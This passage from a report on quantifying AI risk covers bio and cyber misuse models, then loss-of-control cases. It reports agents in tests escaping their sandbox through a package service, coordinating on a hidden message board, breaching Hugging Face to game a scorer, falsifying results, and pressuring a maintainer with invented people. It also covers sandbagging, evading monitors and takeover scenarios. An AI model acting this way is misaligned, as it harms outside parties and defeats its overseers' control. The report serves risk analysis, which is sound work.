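The ranges overlap, but as with the climate scenarios, much of their width comes from uncertainty that both worlds share, such as uncertainty about E and D. The comparison is most sensitive to L and R. Righetti assumes that graduates without laboratory training, and people in the "others" group, become twice as likely to try. Without that assumption, the rough total with AI falls from 1.4% to about 0.8%. Evidence about R is scarce because very few people have attempted such an attack.

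If AI also helped people identify dangerous viruses, Righetti's estimate would rise to 50,000 expected deaths a year, with a range from 3,000 to 984,000. This figure averages many years with no epidemic and a few with an enormous one.

The 11 reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, broadly supported the estimates, though they put the risk with AI somewhat lower. Their support is not fully independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey of reviewers, and Righetti also co-wrote both the 2025 forecasting study and the novice trial.

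The trial still helps check whether AI has crossed the laboratory threshold. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with language models than without them, with a rough 95% interval from 10 points lower to 7 points higher. A 10-point gain therefore looks unlikely for mid-2025 models, but the trial does not rule one out for 2026 models. The tasks were only a substitute for making influenza virus, although most of the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that success at one would correlate closely with success at the other.

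### What safeguards could remove

The scenario in which half of all non-experts could make influenza virus also tested security factors. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% without new measures and 0.4% with them. The measures came in two parts:

- Developers would have to keep the most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them, and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules.
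- Major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders for anything suspicious.

In this scenario, AI raised the risk by 0.95 percentage points over the 0.3% baseline, and the two measures together removed 0.85 points of that increase, or about nine-tenths. Neither measure has to be close to perfect, because an attacker might have to get past both. If each independently stopped two-thirds of the attacks that AI would otherwise add, only a ninth of those attacks would remain. But an attacker skilled enough to defeat one measure may also be better at defeating the other, and then each would have to stop more than two-thirds to achieve the same result.

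The 0.4% figure applies to a world with safeguards that don't fully exist. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, US rules improve DNA screening for federally funded research but don't bind every private supplier. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that anyone can adapt open models in private, outside any regulation. Safeguards on existing models can also be weak. In the study of computer-based biology tasks, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they wanted despite the safeguards.

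DNA screening reduces risk regardless of how much AI helps, because it obstructs anyone who orders dangerous DNA, including people who have never used a language model. In Righetti's model, it would reduce O, the share of capable people who get through. Halving O would halve the risk, from 0.15% to about 0.08% now and from 1.0% to 0.5% with AI. Closed weights and protection against jailbreaks reduce only the part of the risk that comes from AI, so their value depends much more on how much AI helps, which is disputed.

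This makes screening the easier policy to justify to somebody who distrusts the forecasts. But governments can tighten screening rules after a worrying trial result, while nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so governments may have reason to consider limits on open models before they have better evidence.

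## From test scores to expected damage from AI-aided cyberattacks

Unlike human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks happen often enough for researchers to use real records to estimate the risk they pose without AI's help. SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, starts from those records and estimates how much more damage attackers would do with AI of a given ability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. The results are conditional risks, meaning the damage to expect in a year if AI can solve test problems up to a certain difficulty and attackers can use it without restriction.

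### From a benchmark to a dollar figure

The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack. The categories in the method paper allow 560 combinations, so analysts keep a few that are realistic, mostly have precedents, and would probably change if attackers had AI.
2. Split each scenario into parameters that an expert could estimate.
3. Estimate every parameter without AI. This is the baseline.
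4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that provide indirect evidence about the parameters.
5. Ask experts what each parameter would be if AI reached a given score on an indicator.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

For a cyberattack, the parameters fit together like this:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(every step succeeds) × damage per success

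SaferAI's models calculate an attack's probability of success from a chain of steps, like a single path through an event tree. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 groups. One failed step ends the attack, so experts only have to estimate the chance that each step works if the previous one did.

Murray and colleagues considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks as indicators and kept two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws that people were rewarded for reporting. Many of the rejected benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or had another AI mark the answers. Trials that compare people with and without AI would be better evidence, but they are expensive and apply only to the models tested, whereas a benchmark is cheap to run on every new model.

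The experts then consider a series of hypothetical AI systems. For example, they might estimate how likely a criminal group is to complete a certain step if a particular task is the hardest one its AI can reliably solve. In one scenario, each expert had 50 questions to answer because there were ten parameters and five tasks per benchmark. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts discussed their answers as a group and then revised them.

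The simulation turns each answer into a probability distribution. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. It uses one expert at a time because someone who is pessimistic about one parameter is often pessimistic about others, and mixing experts' answers would lose that pattern.

Holding the benchmark score fixed also accounts for some of the correlation between steps, because an AI that helps with one step often helps with others. Engineers similarly hold an earthquake's strength fixed when they estimate whether two pumps will fail.

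### Ransomware against smaller companies

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to restore them. In one SaferAI scenario, groups of about ten criminals use it to attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The criminals also steal data and threaten to publish it.

To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues began with about 700 gangs and individuals who carry out ransomware attacks. They multiplied this by the share that are organised groups of the right size, the share of those that attack companies of this kind, and the shares that use these methods. That left about 10 groups, with a 90% range from 1 to 40. They estimated each group attempts 200 attacks a year, with a range from 75 to 500.

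Nine steps can fail, and their chances of success, from 50% to about 90%, multiply to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this, and the other $165,000 is the average ransom, assuming 30% of victims pay $550,000 each. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is:

10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Since recovery makes up four-fifths of the cost, an AI that doubled the share of victims who pay would raise the damage per attack by only about 20%.

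Murray and colleagues asked human experts and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that answered as five different security specialists, for estimates about AI-aided attacks. The table uses the language model's estimates of the most likely values. "Late-2025 AI" can solve Cybench tasks as hard as one that took the fastest human team 43 minutes, while "saturated" means that AI can solve the hardest tasks the experts considered. The success rates with AI and the bottom row are rough calculations from the published values.

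| Ransomware against smaller companies | Without AI | Late-2025 AI | Saturated benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that every step succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product, per year | About $100 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |

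In this calculation, late-2025 AI multiplies the damage by about two and a half, mostly because the success rate of attacks rises 1.7-fold. The number of groups rises 1.2-fold. Between late-2025 AI and AI that saturates the benchmarks, the number of groups rises the most, by a factor of 1.5. Better network defenses would therefore address most of the first increase, but deterring new criminals becomes more important for the second.

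The full simulation puts the most likely total at $103 million with late-2025 AI (90% range $9 million to $1.7 billion) and $196 million at saturation (90% range $30 million to $2.9 billion). The closeness of the $103 million to the $102 million baseline doesn't show that AI added nothing, because the baseline is a simple product of best guesses, whereas $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. As in Bates's survey, multiplying several uncertain numbers makes the typical result much lower than the average.

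Comparing simulated averages avoids this problem. On that measure, Murray and colleagues found that late-2025 AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in the scenario of email fraud by amateurs. No single parameter explained the increases in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver.

The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. The language model predicted that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. This narrowing is unrelated to how useful AI is to attackers, so the falls are weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less dangerous.

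### How far people and language models agreed

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated the effects of AI only for ransomware against smaller companies, so the other eight scenarios depend on the language model's estimates. A human expert checked those estimates for implausible values.

For the probability of each step, the language model's estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but for quantities such as the number of attackers they were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's, even though the probabilities were close.

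The gap is even harder to dismiss because the experts were considering a less capable AI. The hardest Cybench task they considered for late-2025 AI had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes, while the language model's had taken 43 minutes. The language model's caution may come partly from its instructions, which told one of its five characters, a specialist in defending networks, to be conservative about what attackers can do.

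The language model was also inconsistent. It sometimes estimated a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though its instructions said that such an AI could also solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have been reacting to how relevant each task seemed, or that the difficulty ranking was wrong.

Human experts are not a reliable standard either. One estimated that a parameter would fall to a third of its baseline with AI, apparently without noticing what the baseline was. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts should arguably have been less certain when their answers were far from the group's average, but the correlation between distance and uncertainty ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. A few very high answers also raised the experts' average total, which may partly explain the tenfold gap.

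SaferAI tested whether a reviewer would catch mistakes in a baseline by secretly changing three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring about that expert, but the test involved no one else and covered only estimates for attacks without AI, which can be checked against records.

### Updating a risk estimate as evidence arrives

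Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a different use of conditional probabilities, to determine when an AI model's contribution to cybercrime becomes unacceptable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that many existing thresholds rely on capability tests or narrow scenarios with little connection to evidence of harm. It proposes instead a Bayesian network that combines benchmarks, attacks simulated by testers and other evidence about real threats.

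Their case study is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal money or passwords. They consider how AI makes messages more realistic and personal, automates the systems behind the attacks, and increases their number. They also include defences that use AI.

An invented example shows how evidence would update such a network. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new AI model can run convincing phishing campaigns by itself. Losses have a 60% chance of exceeding an agreed limit if the model can do this and a 10% chance if it can't, so the overall chance is 25%. Testers then try to make the model run a campaign. They would report success 80% of the time if the model had the ability, and would wrongly do so 20% of the time if it didn't.

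If the testers report success, the chance that the model has the ability rises to:

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

The chance of exceeding the limit then rises from 25% to 42%. If the testers report failure, it falls to 15%. The calculation also works in reverse. Learning that losses had exceeded the limit would raise the chance that the model has the ability from 30% to 72%.

SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but are built to calculate expected damage from a benchmark score. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models include too few probabilities to answer other questions, such as how likely one step is to succeed if another has. Having fewer probabilities makes the models quicker to build but less suited to being updated with evidence from a real attack.

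A network like Berkeley's can estimate the probability that losses exceed a limit, but people still have to choose the limit, and Jackson and colleagues do not propose a definitive one. People also have to estimate how reliable each kind of evidence is. In the example, if the test wrongly reported success half the time instead of a fifth of the time, a positive result would raise the chance of exceeding the limit to only 30%.

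The 2026 workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues compares the two approaches and treats their strengths as complementary. People who worked on each approach helped write the paper, so the comparison is informed but not independent. SaferAI's method is more convenient for assessing AI that doesn't exist yet, because an analyst can enter any benchmark score the experts considered. Berkeley's is better suited to monitoring a model after its release, when several kinds of evidence will arrive at different times.

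A third approach, by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), adapts the probabilistic risk assessment used in nuclear engineering. It works through an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, and traces how each could lead to harm. Murray and colleagues quote its formula for the probability of a harmful scenario:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

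If a capability has a 50% chance of existing, a 20% chance of being misused if it exists, and a 10% chance of causing harm if misused, the risk of harm is the product of the three, or 1%. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands instead of precise probabilities. Bands represent the uncertainty better, but multiplying them can give a very vague result. If each of the three probabilities could lie anywhere in a tenfold range, the product could vary a thousandfold.

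Their method searches systematically, so it should find dangers that SaferAI's handful of scenarios would miss, though SaferAI's researchers worry that it could produce an overwhelming number of them. The method's formula doesn't separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts, so it would be less useful than SaferAI's for finding out why ransomware damage had increased.

### Checking the estimates against real attacks

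Even the baseline is hard to check, because criminals rarely publicise failed attacks and victims often hide successful ones. Sources also differ in what they count as an attack. One reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Murray and colleagues calculated that this would mean about 160,000 a year for each person involved, whereas their own estimate is 200 a year for a group of ten, or 20 per person. The 493 million probably includes every automated scan or email.

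One comparison supports the scenario's ransom figures, but not its estimates of recovery costs or the effects of AI. If everyone involved in ransomware earned as much as the criminals in the scenario, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms. The recorded total for 2024 was $813 million.

In the method paper, Murray and colleagues say that a prediction of a tenfold increase in damage would need a review if real losses did not rise. But the mismatch would not show which part of the model was wrong. Recorded ransom payments fell from over $1 billion in 2023 to $813 million in 2024, while AI was improving. Police had disrupted a major ransomware operation, and victims were becoming less willing to pay. SaferAI's models leave out new defences and assume that AI developers' safeguards don't stop attackers. They are closer to scenario projections than to forecasts, so a fall in losses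 doesn't refute them.

The benchmarks are another weak point. Neither has tasks that resemble negotiating a ransom, so SaferAI used Cybench for that parameter, partly because it has encryption puzzles. The models also assume that an AI that solves a hard task can solve every easier one. That wasn't true of OpenAI's o3, the best performer SaferAI could find on BountyBench. The five tasks it solved were 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st when SaferAI ranked all 47 from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113, and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so SaferAI treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

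This version of "current" AI dates from October 2025 and was probably too weak even then, since the BountyBench results did not include newer models. The best Cybench scores rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. By February 2026, the best systems could do 12-hour software tasks, which are far beyond 43-minute puzzles, although they don't test hacking and METR requires less reliability than SaferAI does. The saturated estimates are therefore probably a better guide to the AI of late 2026. But once AI can solve the hardest task, further progress no longer changes the estimated damage.

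A case from early 2025 suggests that the estimated number of attacks could also be too low. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent for data extortion against 17 organisations in a month. By comparison, a group of ten skilled criminals in SaferAI's baseline succeeds about 13 times a year. The attacks were easier because they didn't require encrypting anything, and the case became known because it was unusual. Still, the estimate from SaferAI's language model was only 25% more attempts per group, even when AI had saturated both benchmarks.

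Adding up the nine scenarios would not give the total risk from AI-aided cyberattacks, because many kinds of attack are missing and some of the scenarios overlap. For example, one covers criminals who steal passwords and sell them to ransomware gangs. Its damage includes the ransomware attacks that follow, some of which could also be counted in a ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues suggest linking such models so that the output of one becomes the input of another.

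Entirely new attacks are harder to include. If nobody currently attempts a certain kind of attack, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero, whatever the risk with AI. The same problem arises when AI agents attack computer systems without anyone telling them to, because there are no human attackers to count and no earlier period without AI to use as a baseline.

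## Loss of control: how capability, behaviour, access and oversight change the risk

For attacks that AI agents start on their own, a risk estimate has to begin with the AI system and its setting. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' or society's intentions in ways people cannot correct. The incidents of 2026 were smaller than that, but they show what the risk depends on. Four variables matter most:

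- Capability is what the system can do, such as finding and using an unknown flaw in software.
- Behaviour is how often it acts against its instructions or goes beyond them.
- Access is what it can reach, including the internet, passwords and other agents.
- Oversight is how well people can see what it is doing and stop it in time.

### Why the combination matters

Suppose a company runs an agent a million times, and the agent attempts something forbidden in 1% of runs, or 10,000 times. Weak oversight stops half of the attempts that would otherwise do serious damage, and strong oversight stops 99% of them. All the numbers in this table are invented.

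| Capability | Access | Attempts that would do damage if nobody intervened | Damaging incidents, weak oversight | Damaging incidents, strong oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Closed network | 1 in 100,000 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Low | Internet | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | Under 1 |
| High | Closed network | 1 in 100 | 50 | 1 |
| High | Internet | 1 in 5 | 1,000 | 20 |

With weak oversight, connecting the agent to the internet adds about 5 incidents if its capability is low and 950 if it is high. The effect of behaviour also depends on the other conditions. Cutting the share of runs in which the agent attempts a forbidden action from 1% to 0.1% would prevent 900 incidents for a capable agent with internet access and weak oversight, but hardly any for a weak agent on a closed network.

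The table is too optimistic because it treats the variables as separate. An agent that can find unknown flaws may be able to get out of a closed network, and a more capable agent may also be better at avoiding detection. Capability can therefore be a common cause of failure in both access limits and oversight.

### What the British tests measured

An evaluation that runs the same task many times measures how often a model does something, given the task, access and safeguards that the testers chose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured one such frequency by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in July 2026, in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's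 Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If each run used one model, the actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%), 1 of 35 Sol runs (3%) and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. The 95% ranges are roughly 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5% to 15% for Sol. These ranges are probably too narrow because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages with accounts and instructions, and later agents used them. The other models' clean record is weak evidence because they averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in a tenth of its runs would have about a 40% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs.

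AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers against hacking. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible within the rules. The prompt's flaws can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

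The 8% rate of runs with unsanctioned actions shouldn't be applied to ordinary use, because the public can't buy these models in the configurations AISI tested, most users don't set agents very hard hacking tasks, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. However, many ordinary users give agents internet access without saying what the agents may do with it. The test doesn't show how much of the protection in ordinary use comes from the classifiers and how much from easier tasks.

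Reports from outside such tests don't provide a rate either. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* excludes evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. It includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's published safety reports and three from an OpenAI post, but calculating how often such incidents occur would also require the number of runs without one. METR also can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

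In September, AISI used simulated targets to test for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. It reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, made unsanctioned attacks more often than the company's earlier models. Vague instructions can't fully explain these attacks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that AISI still saw out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases when the task made its scope explicit.

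The increase could come from capability as well as behaviour, because an agent must both attempt an attack and succeed. As a hypothetical example, suppose an older and a newer model each attempt an attack in 30% of runs, but the older one succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the newer one in 90%. The older model would complete attacks in 6% of runs and the newer one in 27%, although both attempted them equally often. Better alignment training would address a rise in attempts, while a rise in skill would make access controls and oversight more important.

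Astra did better than Sol in other conditions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 simulated tasks, and 73 for Sol. If Sol faced the same number of tasks, the rates are about 0.06% and 0.13%. Astra therefore looks about half as dangerous as Sol in this test but more dangerous in the other. Which model is safer depends on the task and the safeguards.

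### How the Hugging Face attack happened

A much larger incident also began in a test in July 2026, when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had blocked direct internet access and meant to keep the agents apart, but let them install software through a shared package service that could reach the internet.

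Agents that were stuck on their tasks began leaving one another messages in this service. They then used previously unknown flaws in the service to get online, where they found login credentials that other people had exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though Sol also took part. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to the attack the next day.

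Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but expected the scorer to reject any that they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the flags would have passed.

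At most about 6% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched found the board. Of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The board may not have caused all of that, since most of its users were already looking for ways to cheat. But there is some direct evidence of influence. OpenAI describes an agent that wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

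Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as one that a model had already solved. Agents also used the board more when OpenAI gave them larger reasoning budgets, some of which were far larger than its products allow.

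OpenAI's technical report calls the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. "Rare" is hard to accept because the test contained the unsolved tasks from the start, OpenAI chose the large budgets, and agents had been leaving messages in the package service since May. Given the first two conditions and the earlier messages, the third condition was fairly likely.

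### Which changes would have stopped it

The reports support some judgements about what would have prevented the attack much better than others.

| Condition in July | Probable result without it | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The package service offered a route to the internet | No attack on Hugging Face | Strong: OpenAI identifies it as the agents' main way out |
| Evaluations resumed on 7 July despite earlier warnings | No attack at that time | Strong: the agents responsible were in the later runs |
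| Nobody monitored the agents' reasoning during the test | An alert more than a day before the breach | Moderate: OpenAI checked its current monitors against the records |
| Agents lacked the instructions and controls used in OpenAI's products | Far fewer attempts to break into infrastructure | Moderate: OpenAI ran preliminary experiments afterwards |
| Agents could exchange messages | A smaller or slower attack | Moderate: Wijk and colleagues doubt that lone agents could have got as far |
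| Many tasks were probably impossible | Fewer agents looking for ways around the rules | Limited: the link could partly reflect longer effort on hard tasks |

Repairing a flaw in the route to the internet does not remove the route. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about and wiped the message board in the process. By 8 July, agents had found another way online and built a new board. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

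An alert also does nothing unless somebody acts on it:

P(people stop the run) = P(alert) × P(people stop the run | alert)

OpenAI's evidence about its monitors covers only whether they raise an alert, but oversight also depends on how staff respond. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. If monitors raise an alert 95% of the time but staff stop the run after only half of those alerts, oversight works less than half the time. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

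The estimate for the monitors may also be too favourable. During its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitoring better at catching this kind of behaviour. If the monitors it now uses include those improvements, they would be less likely to catch a new kind of attack than a repeat of this one.

OpenAI found that using its products' instructions and software could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If the same factor applied to the 1,200 agents on the board, about 12 would remain. That would probably have prevented an attack on this scale. But a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest, so the chance of at least one breach need not fall as much as the number of attempts.

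Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed these findings about safeguards. Wijk and colleagues agreed in advance not to assess the safeguards, and did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers say that, apart from the removals they note, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. Their evidence is strongest on what the agents did and wrote.

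It is even less certain why the model behaved this way. OpenAI found that probing of off-limits systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had rewarded some of this probing. Training is therefore a plausible cause, but the finding doesn't show how much it contributed. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to test this by removing parts of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

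### When models hide their reasoning or recognise a test

OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working on a task. In the Hugging Face attack, these notes were very frank. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some results of their actions to fool the scorer in about 7% of the records they examined. But the agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, so anyone reading it could have seen what they were doing.

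Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Futurum Group describes it as shorter and more compressed, which leaves less to check. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), when researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. It could also sometimes get past internal monitors during simulated sabotage. These results mostly show what Astra can do when someone asks it to hide, and OpenAI found no evidence that it conceals reasoning in unrelated text. OpenAI still says the results show that developers need ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

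Test-based estimates of capability and behaviour can both be unreliable. A model that underperforms on purpose will look less capable than it is, and if a monitor misses sabotage, the model's behaviour will look better than it is. Estimates of oversight are also less reliable if they come from older models whose reasoning was easier to read.

Models that recognise tests create a different problem, because a test may then measure behaviour under a condition that doesn't hold in real use. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, and misbehaves in 0.1% of runs when it thinks it is in a test and 5% when it doesn't. Testers will observe:

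0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% ≈ 1.1%

If the model mistakes only 10% of real tasks for tests, it will misbehave in about 4.5% of them, four times the measured rate.

The error can also go the other way, because a model may break rules more readily when it treats its surroundings as a game. Swapping the two rates in the example gives 4.0% in tests and 0.6% in real use, so the tests would overstate the real rate almost sevenfold. Something like this may have happened in one of Anthropic's hacking exercises. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, and it treated the real systems it encountered as part of the exercise. That would make the incident weaker evidence that Claude is willing to harm real people, but it still involved real systems.

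AISI faced the same uncertainty in July. It could not establish when the Mythos 5 agent understood that its actions affected the real world, or how far it believed the situation was fictional, and its early findings were mixed. On 23 October, AISI published a further study of why the model had pursued the attack.

Researchers often read a model's chain of thought for signs that it has recognised a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which is a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded. As written reasoning becomes shorter, fewer mentions of a test could mean that the model recognises fewer tests or that it writes less down. Poor monitorability therefore makes it harder to correct an estimate for evaluation awareness.

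The system card also warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Even if the model did not recognise that it was being tested, 1,000 runs without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A model with a 0.3% failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million runs.

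## Loss of control: how time, competition and political will change the risk

Developers need time to test AI systems, find out why they misbehave and fix them. How much time they have depends on how close their rivals are and on whether company leaders and governments are willing to slow down. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research estimates the risk of an AI takeover, a severe form of loss of control in which AI systems seize power from people. He puts it at 7% if countries agree on a long slowdown and at 75% if hardly anyone tries to prevent a takeover.

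### Five levels of political will

| Greenblatt's plan | Who makes the effort | Time for safety work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Countries, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead over rivals | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Little or none |
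| E | Almost nobody | Little or none |

Under Plans C and D, people try to make AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the safety research, rather than expecting to solve the whole problem themselves.

In July 2026, Greenblatt and five co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a more detailed set of plans. The AI Futures Project is a US non-profit that writes scenarios about advanced AI. The new plans keep the earlier plans' letters but change some definitions. In Plan B, for example, the United States sabotages Chinese AI development. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises what Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2040*, expects to happen if somebody attempts each plan from early 2029.

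| AI 2040 plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Risk of takeover (Lifland) | Chance the plan happens (five authors) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of Chinese AI | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: US regulation of its own developers | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: leading developer spends some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
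| D: race, with at least 1% of resources spent on safety | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

All of these figures are individual judgements, not measurements. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

His co-authors disagree widely about the level of risk. For Plan D, Hamamoto reports estimates from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project). For Plan C, Greenblatt says about 20% and Kokotajlo about 70%. But moving from Plan D to Plan C lowers Greenblatt's estimate by about 25 percentage points and Kokotajlo's by about 20, so they nearly agree on how much the extra effort reduces the risk.

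The authors' estimates of takeover risk under Plan A range from 19% to 30%. If Greenblatt is one of the authors, he has become much less optimistic about a slowdown than he was in 2025, or he thinks the newer version of the plan is worse.

### The overall risk, and what would change it

Combining these risks into an overall probability requires a probability for each plan. The midpoints of the ranges in the last column are 9% for Plan A, 11.5% for B, 16.5% for C+, 15% for C and 37.5% for D. With those weights, Lifland's risks average about 61%. The weights total 89.5%, and the remaining 10.5% covers other futures, such as an indefinite halt to AI development. Depending on how dangerous those futures are, the overall risk is between about 54% and 65%. This is only a rough guide, since it combines one author's risk estimates with five authors' odds for the plans.

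The effect of making one plan more likely at the expense of another doesn't depend on those odds:

change in overall risk = probability moved × (risk under the new plan − risk under the old plan)

Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.1 × (75 − 28) = 4.7 percentage points. Moving them to Plan C instead lowers it by only 1.5 points. With Greenblatt's 2025 figures, moving ten points from Plan E to Plan A lowers the risk by 6.8 points.

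Greenblatt still recommends working mainly on Plans C and D. This makes sense if Plan A is unlikely whatever anyone does, because preparation for a likely plan is more likely to be used. Suppose preparation cuts the risk under a plan by a tenth. Greenblatt now gives Plan D a 28% chance of happening and a 45% risk, so the overall risk would fall by about 1.3 percentage points. The most optimistic author gives Plan A at most a 15% chance, so cutting its risk from 7% to 6.3% would lower the overall risk by only about 0.1 points.

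A world with the political will to agree on a ten-year slowdown probably also has more competent regulators and more careful companies than one without it. As in the earlier pause example, some of the gap between 7% and 75% may come from those differences rather than from the slowdown itself.

### What time, rivals and secrecy do

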